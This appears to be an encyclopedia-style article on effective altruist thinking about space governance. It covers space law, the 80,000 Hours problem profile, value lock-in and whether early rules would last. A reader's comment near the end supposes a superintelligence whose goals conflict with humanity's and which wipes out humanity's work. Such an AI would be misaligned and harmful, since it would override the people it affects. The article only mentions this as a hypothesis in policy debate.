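# Effective altruist work on space governance before 2025

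## Why effective altruists took an interest in space law

Space governance means the laws, norms and institutions that shape what states, companies and settlers do in space, and the means of enforcing them. Most people who work on it deal with satellites, debris, weapons and, more recently, mining. Between 2020 and 2024, a handful of writers from the effective altruism movement argued that humanity should work out the rules for settling other worlds before anyone can settle them on a large scale.

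Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time. Its members compare "cause areas", groups of related problems such as malaria, factory farming or nuclear war, and ask where one more donation or career would achieve the most. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the rough number of hours in a career, gives career advice on this basis. It publishes "problem profiles", which each assess one global problem for people choosing what to work on.

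The profiles apply a test with three parts. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem, or a given share of it. Solvability, which many effective altruists call tractability, is how far the problem would yield to more effort. Neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. The parts multiply together:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

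The last factor is neglectedness. A sixth person joining a field of five adds 20 per cent to it, while one more person in a field of 500 adds 0.2 per cent. A problem can therefore score well even if progress looks slow, provided that the stakes are very large and hardly anyone is working on it, which is roughly the case for space governance. The test is fragile here because the scale term can be astronomically large while the solvability term is close to a guess, which makes the product no more reliable than the guess.

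The argument that the scale is large comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Fin Moorhouse explains the link to space in 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a problem profile first published in 2022 and updated since. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, but stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. If humanity's descendants ever spread widely, almost everyone in the future might live somewhere other than Earth, very likely in artificial structures rather than on planets.

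Those lives could go badly. Moorhouse mentions weapons that favour the attacker, territory going to the greediest pioneers, and settlers with no friendlier regime within reach. So the quality of government in space would matter a great deal. But this is a reason to work on space law now only if rules made in the next few decades will still have some predictable effect much later. Moorhouse calls this "far from certain", and most of the disagreement about the cause area is ultimately about whether it is true.

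### The law they started from

The main source of space law is the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967, came into force that October, and had 118 parties in late 2025. Article I allows all states to explore and use space, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Most later disputes concern Article II, under which space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private firms do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.

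The treaty has only a few provisions that would apply to a settlement. The state that registers a spacecraft or station keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. A base on the Moon must be open to representatives of other parties if they give reasonable notice and their states allow the same access in return. No article covers a community that wants to make its own laws. Any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

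The treaty's limits on military activity are narrower than some effective altruist writing suggests. Article IV bans stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, but its ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres covers only celestial bodies. A note in the 80,000 Hours profile wrongly describes this second ban as applying throughout space. Article IV does not stop a state from putting a conventional weapon in orbit or testing a missile against one of its own satellites. Even a nuclear-armed ballistic missile may cross space on the way to its target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains, although some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space. The error does little harm to the profile's argument, which includes a call for new arms control in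 orbit, because the gap in the law is wider than the note implies.

The treaty also doesn't specify who owns ore or ice after someone mines it. One reading is that extracting and selling it is a kind of appropriation, which Article II forbids. The other is that a company can own what it extracts without anyone owning the ground, much as fishers own their catch but not the sea.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and called for an international regime to govern their exploitation when that was "about to become feasible". No major spacefaring nation has ratified it. 80,000 Hours attributes this to the heritage clause, which strongly suggested that whoever did the mining would have to share the rewards in full. The agreement itself calls for "equitable sharing", with special consideration for developing countries and for countries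 that contributed to exploration. But a state that expected to be among the first to mine had little reason to join before it knew what that would mean in practice. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants rules well ahead of time, because the drafters started early and left the detailed rules for later, and the major spacefaring nations still stayed out.

Governments have begun to decide for themselves who owns resources extracted in space. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which recognises the property rights of American citizens and companies in the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg followed with a law meant to attract foreign space firms, and the United Arab Emirates passed one that covers any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary there. Lawyers still dispute whether a state can grant property rights in resources that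 it is not allowed to claim itself.

The United States used the Artemis Accords to seek wider support for its reading of the Outer Space Treaty. NASA and the State Department drafted the accords, and eight countries signed them on 13 October 2020. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) sets out non-binding principles for civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. It affirms that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation under Article II of the treaty. Its section on "deconfliction" provides for safety zones, areas around a site where operators notify one another and coordinate to avoid interference. The principles apply to governments, not companies, and exclude national security activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*.

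Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, complained that the plan was too centred on the United States. Russia and China have a rival lunar programme, the International Lunar Research Station. Countries have nonetheless kept joining the Accords, and Vietnam became the 78th and latest signatory on 28 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Thailand, Senegal and Serbia take part in both the Accords and the Chinese-Russian programme. Because the Accords are non-binding, signatures cannot settle what Article II means, but each one makes the permissive reading slightly harder to overturn.

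### Delay, lock-in and the long reflection

Longtermists brought their own arguments about the very long term to space law. The oldest is in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which concludes that reducing risk should take priority over settling space quickly. Bostrom accepted that if space could support enormous numbers of good lives, every year of delay in settling it would prevent a great many of them. But in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he reasons that galaxies last for billions of years while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so "the consideration of risk trumps the consideration of opportunity cost".

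The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the usable future lasts *T* years, that value builds up at a steady rate, and that settlement starts *d* years late. The delay then costs a fraction *d*/*T* of the total. A delay of ten million years out of one billion costs 1 per cent, and out of ten billion it costs 0.1 per cent. Now let *p* be the chance that the future goes well if humanity hurries, and *q* the chance if it waits. Waiting is the better choice whenever

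*q* × (1 − *d*/*T*) > *p*

If the chance of success, *p*, is 50 per cent and there are a billion usable years, a ten-million-year delay is worthwhile if it raises *p* by just over half a percentage point. A fifty-year delay, which is closer to what a slow treaty negotiation might cause, would use up five millionths of one per cent of the usable years.

The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones. Someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since those people could miss the benefits altogether. The calculation also shows only that little would be lost by waiting, not that anything done during the wait would improve the odds. For space law, the second claim is harder to establish.

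Bostrom's argument gives rules particular urgency only if later generations might be unable to correct a bad start. The worry is "value lock-in", in which one set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Space offers an unusual route to lock-in. "Eternity in six hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes the engineering a civilisation might use to spread between galaxies. It relies on self-replicating probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to further stars. 80,000 Hours compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that produces many more acorns.

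Since the copying happens at the destination, the civilisation that starts the process has to launch only the first wave. The title comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's total energy output, if people had first built enough collectors around the Sun to capture it. That condition would be very hard to meet, and nobody has built a machine of the kind the scenario needs. Moorhouse considers the scenario most likely if advanced AI dramatically speeds up technological progress. But if it did happen, probes launched in one short burst might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, and the people who sent them would find the decision very hard to reverse.

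Holden Karnofsky drew the political conclusion in a blog post that 80,000 Hours also quotes. (Karnofsky then ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects including 80,000 Hours, as the profile discloses.) Whoever runs the expansion, Karnofsky wrote, might be able to choose who is in charge of the settlements and what values their societies hold, "in a way that is stable for many billions of years". Such stability is conceivable partly because the probes might carry no biological humans, only what is needed to run or recreate human minds in digital form. Regimes on Earth fall partly because rulers die, successors disagree and neighbours interfere. A settlement of digital minds, far from any neighbour and running on software that its founders designed, might avoid all three, though it might also drift in ways that its founders never foresaw.

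If a few decisions could be that permanent, it seems sensible to think hard before making them. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. In Toby Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first brings the risk of its own destruction down to a low and stable level, then reflects on what kind of future would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks that many centuries of reflection would be worthwhile before people lock in their values or spread to the stars. He doubts that anything so orderly will happen, and treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate.

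By Bostrom's arithmetic, a pause of that length would lose little, since even a thousand years is a ten-thousandth of one per cent of a billion years. The pause would be hard to maintain in the probe scenario, because one government or company that launched early could settle the outcome by itself while everyone else was still deliberating. A long reflection therefore needs some agreement about who may leave and when, along with a way to enforce it. Present law provides neither, and Article I of the Outer Space Treaty works against such limits by guaranteeing every state the freedom to explore and use space. Moorhouse's profile suggests making time for a period of reflection before any potentially irreversible project to spread through space. However, detailed rules written now could themselves entrench the ideas of people who have not yet done that reflection.

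The writings and organisations that took up these ideas came within three years of one another. The dates are those on the EA Forum's *Space governance* page, an index kept by the movement's main discussion site:

- 7 January 2020: Tobias Baumann's essay "Space governance is important, tractable and neglected".
- 14 February 2022: Fin Moorhouse's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, which reached the Forum on 8 May.
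- 9 May 2022: Carson Ezell's "Influencing United Nations Space Governance".
- 10 July 2022: the announcement of the Center for Space Governance.
- 12 September 2022: the announcement of the Space Futures Initiative, also by Ezell.

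## Baumann's 2020 case for agreeing on rules before settlement

Tobias Baumann, who works mainly on preventing extreme suffering, opened the discussion in January 2020 with a short essay on the EA Forum. Baumann argued that effective altruists had overlooked space governance and that some of them should study it, though not many should make a career of it. The essay is mainly about how the states, companies and communities that one day settle space on a large scale will make decisions and deal with one another, with little about satellites and debris.

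Baumann argues that good rules might let groups with very different aims share vast resources on terms that almost all of them would welcome, while escalating conflict could cause horrors on a scale never seen on Earth. Later generations will know more, but Baumann's main reason for starting now is that once settlers have spread out, nobody may be able to enforce an agreement between them. The present uncertainty about who may take what could also set off a race for resources and make war between great powers more likely.

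### Enforcement over light years

An agreement between parties with different interests usually needs someone who can notice a breach and respond to it. In space both steps take time, since no signal or ship can travel faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.3 light years away, so a message and its answer take at least 8.6 years. If a settlement there broke a rule and Earth sent a police force at a tenth of the speed of light, the news would take 4.3 years to reach Earth and the ships another 43 years to reach the settlement, which gives the rule-breakers about 47 years to prepare. Baumann's other example is a galaxy about 2.5 million light years away (the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large one), where an exchange of signals would take five million years.

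Baumann infers that agreements between distant settlements may hold only if each settlement has its own surveillance and enforcement from the day it is founded. These would be hard to add later, so people would have to agree on the rules before the ships left.

Current law relies on governments being able to keep watch from home. Haqq-Misra (2023) points out in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that the treaty duty to supervise private firms probably extends to missions to other stars. But a state whose company founded a settlement there would learn of events more than four years after they happened.

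The argument from distance is much weaker within the solar system. Zach Weinersmith, co-author of the sceptical book *A City on Mars*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and a flight takes about six months. European governments once ran colonies that took as long to reach. Yet Baumann's case for urgency rests partly on the possibility that people will start settling other planets within the next few centuries, and the first of those would be nearby. Distance is a reason to agree on rules before the first launch to another star, which could come long after the first town on Mars.

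Baumann left open how built-in enforcement would work and listed it as a question for research. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) offers a more detailed design, developed from a passing suggestion by the AI Futures Project. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", with orders to enforce a short universal code: respect other settlements' property, do not endanger the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. To do this, the AI would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in the settlement, so it would monitor heavy industry and the building of other AIs. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Legitimate authorities elsewhere could send changes to the code, although these would travel no faster than light.

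Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce the narrow code and nothing else. One fault could affect every settlement if all the copies were identical, but using different copies would raise the chance that at least one was flawed. Built-in enforcement would make the rules last, but it would also be a form of value lock-in and give enormous power to whoever wrote them.

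### Who may do what with a star system

Baumann is particularly concerned with s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. These include war between settlements, and a settlement's rulers inflicting suffering within their own territory while everyone else is too far away to intervene. Baumann therefore rejects the arrangement that may well emerge by default, in which each owner gets a share of space and does as it likes there. Such property rights would suit commercial and selfish interests but leave nobody able to stop a moral catastrophe.

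This worry is harder to dismiss when there are many settlements. Suppose each of a million independent settlements has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a place of mass suffering. The chance that at least one does is above 99.99 per cent, and on average about ten would. Someone who thinks that good lives elsewhere can outweigh suffering might accept this, but someone who gives priority to preventing the worst suffering would not. That difference in values explains much of why cosmic policing appeals to people who work on s-risks.

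Baumann sketches three alternatives, on the assumption that someone could enforce them. Communication delays would affect each one differently.

Under property with a veto, owners would keep their territory, but enough other actors together could stop a use they considered malicious. News of that use would have to reach them, and their veto would then have to travel back. A harmful project at the nearest star would therefore run for at least 8.6 years before a veto from Earth arrived, and one across the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years wide, could run for 200,000 years. The veto would be of little use unless the other actors cast it in advance, as a list of forbidden uses for a local enforcer to apply, and they could not list harms that nobody had yet imagined.

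Licensing works better when communication is slow. Settlers would receive rights to use certain resources in certain ways, perhaps with permission from a central authority, much as builders need planning permission on Earth. Because settlers may not proceed until a permit arrives, delays hold up the applicant rather than leaving victims exposed. The authority could also issue some permits before departure. Still, a settler who must wait 8.6 years for each answer has a strong reason to build without a permit, so the scheme needs a local inspector who can stop the work. Over longer distances, the inspector would also have to grant the permits, and would then effectively be the local government.

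A commons under shared democratic control looks hardest to run. Citing Elinor Ostrom's work, Weinersmith pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that communities on Earth have managed pastures and fisheries well for centuries, often by limiting who may use them and how much. But herders can see what their neighbours take and meet to change the rules, and settlers light years apart could do neither quickly enough for it to be useful. Each star system could run its own commons, but outsiders would again have no say in what happened there.

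Any arrangement people chose would therefore depend on rules fixed before departure and an enforcer strong enough to apply them locally. In Baumann's ideal, humanity would likewise first find a fair compromise between everyone's values and interests, much as in the long reflection, and then settle space according to it. Baumann concedes that this would take a massive improvement in how humanity governs itself, which is arguably unrealistic for the foreseeable future. A commenter on the essay concluded that research should come first, because nobody yet knew which regime would be good and effective altruists therefore had no specific reform to lobby for.

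### Whether early rules would last

Several readers doubted that rules written now would still matter by the time space was settled. Effective altruists call this washout, meaning that later events or decisions override an early action's influence. One commenter compared space with the American frontier. The United States often made treaties with Native American peoples and lived beside them fairly peacefully until settlers or the government wanted their resources badly enough. It then invented treaty violations as a pretext or used force without one. The same commenter acknowledged that the laws of war still constrain states somewhat, although the most powerful can often escape them.

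Another reader, who had lost motivation to write about space governance because of such concerns, described how the balance of power would shift. Early colonies would depend on Earth for supplies, as the International Space Station does, so Earth could largely dictate terms. Later, distance would make both aid and coercion harder, and the colonies would probably become more independent. Rules made today would influence that later period only if they lasted through the earlier one.

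Baumann had anticipated a version of this objection in the essay, in which transformative AI causes the disruption. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Baumann replies that laws and ways of governing can last a long time, and that early ones may set precedents for later ones to build on. Baumann finds this most plausible if the change is gradual and involves many actors.

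A rule with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 100 years and a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300. To have an even chance of lasting 300 years, it would need a nearly 98 per cent chance of surviving each decade. Many real institutions do much worse. Weinersmith cited research by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton that put the average life of a national constitution at about 19 years. At a constant rate of failure, a constitution would have about a half per cent chance of lasting a century.

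The assumption of a constant rate matters a great deal, because some rules are fragile and others robust, and it is hard to tell them apart beforehand. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be fragile, with an 81 per cent chance of surviving each decade, or robust, with a 99 per cent chance. Its chance of surviving the first decade is still 90 per cent, but its chance of lasting 300 years is now 37 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the robust kind. The United States Constitution has lasted over 200 years, which shows that such outliers exist. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost six decades, but this is weak evidence, since no state has yet had much to gain from seizing territory in space. The treaties with Native American peoples also held while the stronger party had little interest in the land.

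A rule can also have influence after it lapses, which Baumann calls precedent. Weinersmith gave the example of the law of the sea, where philosophical writing from one era later became law. The washout figures therefore understate the influence of rules, though a precedent's effect is harder to predict than that of a rule still in force.

The same arithmetic is a reason to wait. If a rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, one written ten years before the first interstellar launch has a 90 per cent chance of still being in force when it is needed, against 4 per cent for one written 300 years before. Writing rules early makes sense mainly if people might later write them badly or not at all. One commenter thought this could happen because the need for rules might become apparent suddenly once settlement had begun. The commenter argued that political leaders would then be better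 served by proposals that had already been debated at length than by a hasty emergency measure.

### Answers from people who doubt settlement itself

Baumann's argument assumes that people or their successors will want to live around other stars and that others will let them go. In a later reply under the essay, Baumann was more sceptical that large-scale settlement would happen any time soon. Other writers questioned whether it would happen in that form, or whether it should.

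David Mathers started from the difficulty of enforcement in Arb Research's *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, posted to the Forum in May 2023. If no government in the solar system can control a settlement beyond the closest few stars, a government that founds one gives up direct control of all the resources the settlement uses. It might prefer to send machines that harvest energy and materials and bring them back. The machines might copy themselves to reach further stars, but they would never set up a self-sufficient society. Transporting resources back would waste some of them, and harvesting equipment would be less able to defend itself than an advanced colony, but there would be no independent civilisations to go to war with one another.

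Mathers wrote this after a couple of days' thought and without a scientific background, and advised readers to treat it with caution. A commenter replied that a government able to lock in its settlers' values would have less need for direct control, and Mathers agreed. Another difficulty is that machines that can copy themselves and build industry at another star are close to being a settlement, and a government would have to trust them not to become one. They would need much the same built-in restraint that Baumann wants for colonies. If the idea did work, most of humanity's descendants might remain in the solar system, where ordinary law enforcement is much more likely to succeed.

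The political scientist Daniel Deudney went further in *Dark Skies* (2020). According to Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), he regards expansion into space as an existential risk in itself. He thinks separate worlds could not share a government. Their inhabitants would come to differ in their values and even their bodies, and these differences would contribute to conflict. Earth would be especially vulnerable because its strong gravity makes it easy to drop things on and hard to launch things from. Deudney worries most about nuclear weapons and the ability to steer asteroids. Weinersmith, who likes the book, explained that giving many governments and companies the power to move asteroids could easily be more dangerous than the natural risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such an impact happens perhaps once in 50 to 100 million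 years, which is a chance of one or two in a million per century.

Deudney concludes that humanity should not settle space, or at least not for several centuries, a conclusion that The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* calls surprising. Fenwick had seen few longtermists engage with Deudney's book, and recommended it as thoughtful but found it repetitive and polemical. Fenwick mainly complained that Deudney says little about AI or digital people and doesn't face up to the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. A *Book review* (2023) on the blog Bayesian Investor, by a self-declared adversary of Deudney, praised the book for describing opposing views accurately but found little support for its prediction that Deudney's policies would turn out better. Outside effective altruism, Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, thought Deudney's programme of arms control, environmental agreements and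 protection against asteroids, which doesn't depend on a ban on settlement, was "eminently sensible".

Fenwick's point about coercion is serious, but a ban would at least be easier to police than a scattered civilisation, since every launch would start from one planet. Marko Kovic considers a ban politically unrealistic because governments and companies already have settlement as an implicit goal. His paper *Risks of space colonization* (Kovic 2021), which first appeared in the same month as Baumann's essay, lists dangers that include wars of independence, extremist colonies and conflict between settlements whose cultures have drifted apart. Kovic sees governance as the best way to start reducing these dangers, but wants any legal framework to be provisional and easy to change, because nobody can foresee the conditions it will face. This is in tension with Baumann's enforcement argument,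 which calls for rules that settlers cannot easily undo. Kovic also doubts that meaningful governance will arrive in time, given the little progress made in recent decades.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Weinersmith advised humanity to "wait and go big", with perhaps a century of research followed by large settlements, rather than a small outpost soon. A Martian society that could survive the loss of Earth would probably need around a million people. The lowest estimate Weinersmith had found was 100,000, which assumed big advances in robotics. The longest continuous stay in space is 437 days, and nobody knows whether children could develop normally there. The most ambitious trial of a sealed habitat, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, supported eight people for two years in the early 1990s, but its managers had to pump in oxygen.

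Size would also affect how free the settlers were. Weinersmith expects a small settlement to resemble a company town, where one employer controls the jobs and the housing. On Mars the employer would also control the oxygen, and a worker who fell out with the employer might have no way to leave. A large settlement with several employers would give people some choice.

Weinersmith would use the waiting time for work on reproduction, closed ecosystems and governance, and would model governance on the International Seabed Authority. Companies backed by states apply to the Authority to explore and then mine the deep ocean floor, and they may have to share some of the benefits with poorer countries. The Authority is slow and bureaucratic, but Weinersmith sees little worth mining in space soon, so the delay would do little harm. The law behind the Authority took decades to negotiate but won wide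 acceptance, unlike the Moon Agreement.

Weinersmith was not optimistic that governments would act in time. International law seldom addresses a problem before it arises, and even the first space rules came about partly because American and Soviet nuclear explosions in space in the early 1960s had frightened both sides. Lawmakers can also act too early, before they know what they need to regulate.

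Most of Weinersmith's case for delay concerns human bodies and the habitats they need. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about sending digital minds instead, which Weinersmith had thought little about. Digital minds would need no oxygen, crops or safe pregnancies, so they could leave much sooner, and Earth would have as much trouble enforcing an agreement with them as with human settlers.

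## The 80,000 Hours problem profile of 2022

Baumann also suggested space governance to 80,000 Hours, whose staff had posted a list of neglected problems on the EA Forum and asked what was missing. 80,000 Hours then added "governance of outer space" to its "potential highest priorities", problems that might be as pressing as its main ones but that it had not investigated enough to know. Fin Moorhouse, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, investigated the problem and wrote the 2022 profile, later shortening it for the Forum.

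### A small field and a changing rating

80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, counting academics, corporate planners and staff at national and international agencies. Fewer than five people research it from a longtermist perspective, and their combined work may amount to no more than one full-time job.

The problem looks much more neglected on the smaller figure, because one more full-time researcher would double that field but barely change the larger one. The smaller figure is right only if the long-term questions are a separate problem, in which case their solvability must also be judged separately. Moorhouse thinks researchers could make progress on arms control and debris, but warns that other areas may be "unusually speculative". The long-term questions may therefore be less solvable, which would offset much of the advantage they gain from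 being more neglected.

Influencing decisions looks harder than doing research, because powerful states and companies lead the negotiations and mostly follow their existing interests. Moorhouse cites Viktor Zhdanov as a hopeful precedent. Zhdanov was a Soviet deputy health minister who in 1958 proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide, and the disease was gone by 1977. But every country could expect to benefit from that campaign within a generation, which is not true of rules for other star systems.

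80,000 Hours still rated space governance a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. The current version of the profile, which includes figures from mid-2025, uses the more guarded label "sometimes recommended". Work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good openings than for its top problems.

The organisation has also changed its priorities, deciding in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says that its "emerging priorities" now focus on speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. In late 2026, space governance is among these priorities, alongside the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human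 influence to AI.

The exact rank of space governance is unclear. On the 80,000 Hours list of problems, it comes after loss of control over AI, AI-enabled power grabs and pandemics, and before great power conflict, factory farming and climate change. But the site's menu puts all of those among the "core problems", above the emerging priorities. The site's archive has only eight items on space governance, six of them podcasts, and Moorhouse's is still the only problem profile. The topic's current place probably reflects the organisation's views on AI more than any new finding about space law.

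Some Forum users doubted that space governance deserved such a place. One, who expected to help award commercial research grants in the field, struggled to rate it as highly as 80,000 Hours did. *space governance is not a cause area*, a Forum post, argues instead that work on space supports most other causes, much as building the effective altruism community does, so ranking it against them makes little sense. On that view, space governance would have dropped off the list in June 2025, when 80,000 Hours removed such "meta" problems because they were hard to compare with the rest.

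### Founding documents and fast probes

Moorhouse describes two ways decisions made in the next few decades might shape life in space much later. In the first, people spread gradually to self-sustaining settlements over a century or more. The model is the United States Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. Moorhouse thinks it has more or less continually reinforced democratic government and the freedoms of speech and assembly. A founding document for space, or a substantial extension of the Outer Space Treaty, might do the same for settlements.

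In a footnote, Moorhouse takes back much of this. Most constitutions last nowhere near as long, so readers should start out "very sceptical" that a space constitution written today would survive long enough to matter. The analogy is also weak because the American founders were writing rules for an existing country they would live in, while anyone drafting a constitution for Mars now would be writing for a society that does not yet exist. Its eventual members might see no reason to accept the draft.

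The second scenario is rapid settlement by self-replicating probes. To matter here, a rule would only have to be in force on launch day, not survive centuries of politics, since the probes would carry its effects with them. If a rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, one written fifty years before the launch has about a 59 per cent chance of still applying. This makes the rapid scenario the stronger argument for early work if it is realistic, which Moorhouse lists as an open research question.

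### Keeping projects reversible

Because nobody knows what kind of future would be best, Moorhouse wants humanity to keep its options open, partly by taking time to reflect first. But having no rules could also close off options. If the most expansionist groups came to dominate an uncoordinated scramble, the result might be as hard to undo as a bad constitution.

Moorhouse therefore suggests research into ways of changing or reversing large projects after they begin. One speculative idea is an agreement that every uncrewed mission must be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that people could send new instructions if the world later agreed that a settlement should change course.

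How well this would work depends on the probe's speed. If a probe left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and Earth sent a recall order a year later, the order would gain only a hundredth of a light year on the probe each year. It would catch up about a century after launch, some 99 light years away. The probe would reach any nearer star first and might already have started copying itself there. If the probe travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the order would catch up about 40 days after it was sent. Moorhouse notes that radio signals also fade over long distances. Each copy of the probe would need to inherit both the receiver and the disposition to obey, and someone would have to decide whose messages counted as humanity's.

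Moorhouse mainly asks for preparation, such as deciding in advance how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons. The profile does not call for a moratorium on settling space. Moorhouse doubts that delay is the only strategy, because a serious delay can require more international agreement than anyone could achieve while companies and armed forces have strong reasons to proceed. The 2022 Forum version added that delay might sometimes be a bad strategy, but the current page omits this. Moorhouse also does not want to speed up settlement, for the reasons Bostrom gave about risk and delay.

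### Why distant claims may be easier to settle

Moorhouse thinks governments may find it easier to agree about other star systems than about practical matters such as debris. Any particular state is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so it should care less about gains in the far future.

As an invented example, a state might have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, and humanity a 0.1 per cent chance. The state would then have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, and humanity about 61 per cent. A claim that becomes valuable only after 500 years would be worth less than a seventh as much to the state as to humanity. Over 50 years, their chances of surviving are 78 and 95 per cent, so the state has nearly as much reason as humanity to care about an asteroid mine that opens within a few decades.

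States would therefore give up little by conceding far-off claims, and might use their votes on such matters to show goodwill. Baumann had similarly argued in 2020 that governments mostly compete over short-term issues, so outsiders may be able to shape long-term rules without opposing established interests. A third reason, from 80,000 Hours' earlier list, is that while settlement is far off, interest groups cannot easily tell which peculiar rules would favour them, and may accept a fair process.

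These arguments explain why a state might sign an agreement, but not why it would keep it. A concession is easy to make partly because the government making it will probably be gone before it has to be honoured. Baumann also saw that governments with little at stake may not bother to discuss the matter. Moorhouse admits that the argument may not hold in practice, and treats whether the agreements would last as a separate question. The failure of the Moon Agreement, written decades before anyone could mine the Moon, is discouraging.

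### Satellites and debris

Moorhouse's more immediate reason for the work is to prevent conflict on Earth, which does not require any rule to last for centuries. By mid-2025 more than 10,000 working satellites were in low Earth orbit, up from the nearly 4,000 reported in the Forum version of 2022. Some give early warning of missile launches, and a state that suddenly lost them would be much less sure whether it was under attack. India, China, Russia and the United States are all developing ways to disable satellites. Debris is also a danger, since a fragment a millimetre across can end a mission, and no international authority both monitors and enforces traffic rules in orbit. Moorhouse favours arms-control agreements, binding or not, and better incentives to clean up debris. Two Forum commenters who had worked on space expected less from UN treaties. One, an aerospace engineer, thought American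 law would be more detailed and forceful, noting that the 19 countries then in the Artemis Accords accounted for 1,601 of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021. The engineer still saw a place for universal treaties against dangers such as a rogue self-replicating probe. The other, from Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give effectively, preferred norms and industry standards because cheating on a treaty would be easy. For example, a craft built to remove debris could also remove an enemy's satellite.

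### Rules that lock in mistakes

Early rules might do harm precisely because they last. Let *s* be the chance that a rule written now survives until it matters, and *p* the chance that it is better than what later generations would have written. If the gain from a better rule is *b* and the loss from a worse one is *h*, the expected value of writing it now is

*s* × (*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*)

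A more durable rule has a higher *s*, which increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain. If the two are equal, writing the rule early is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50 per cent. That is a demanding standard for authors who know less about space than their successors will. The American Constitution also illustrates the possible loss, because it protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war and an amendment in 1865.

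80,000 Hours had earlier given the "stickiness" of treaties and constitutions, which are hard to renegotiate, as a reason to start soon. Moorhouse accepts that this stickiness also counts against drafting or lobbying for space law now, if later generations will have better ideas and similar opportunities to act on them. The objection applies much less to cautious research, unless people mistake its tentative conclusions for firm ones. Moorhouse is therefore not keen on public campaigning while researchers are still working out what good space governance looks like.

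Some advocates of space settlement oppose any rules from Earth because they hope to escape overbearing governments. Moorhouse replies that governance includes voluntary coalitions, and that preventing overreaching rules would also be useful. The first steps into space may still need some worldwide rules, even if the best long-run arrangement leaves settlements largely to themselves.

The reversibility proposals are less vulnerable to this objection because they don't require knowing which future is best, only that later people should be able to change course. A detailed scheme for dividing up the galaxy would need much more foresight.

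### If AI comes first

The last objection in the profile is that AI may make work on space governance obsolete. Widespread settlement beyond Earth looks very hard without the automation that transformative AI would bring, so such AI would probably arrive first. It might then change the political order and undo any rules already written. If so, anyone who cares about the future in space might do better to work on AI.

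When the profile reached the Forum, a reader complained that it should have given far more prominence to the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would make early work on space matter little. In the reader's example, a self-sustaining Mars settlement would take 80 years without superintelligence, but superintelligence arrives after 60. If its goals conflict with humanity's, the 60 years of work could be lost along with humanity itself. If it does what people want, it might make the same progress within about five years. The reader thought early norms would help mainly in less likely cases, such as several national AI systems failing to cooperate.

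Another commenter replied that this would count against almost everything except AI safety. The first disagreed, arguing that someone saved by a health charity today may live for decades before such AI arrives, whereas rules for interstellar travel achieve little until somebody is ready to travel.

Moorhouse conceded most of the argument, accepting that almost all futures in which space matters greatly this century involve transformative AI, and that the long-term benefits of space governance depend on first getting AI to pursue the right goals. Moorhouse was therefore much less enthusiastic about long-term space governance than about work on AI, though the objection did not affect the case for arms control in orbit.

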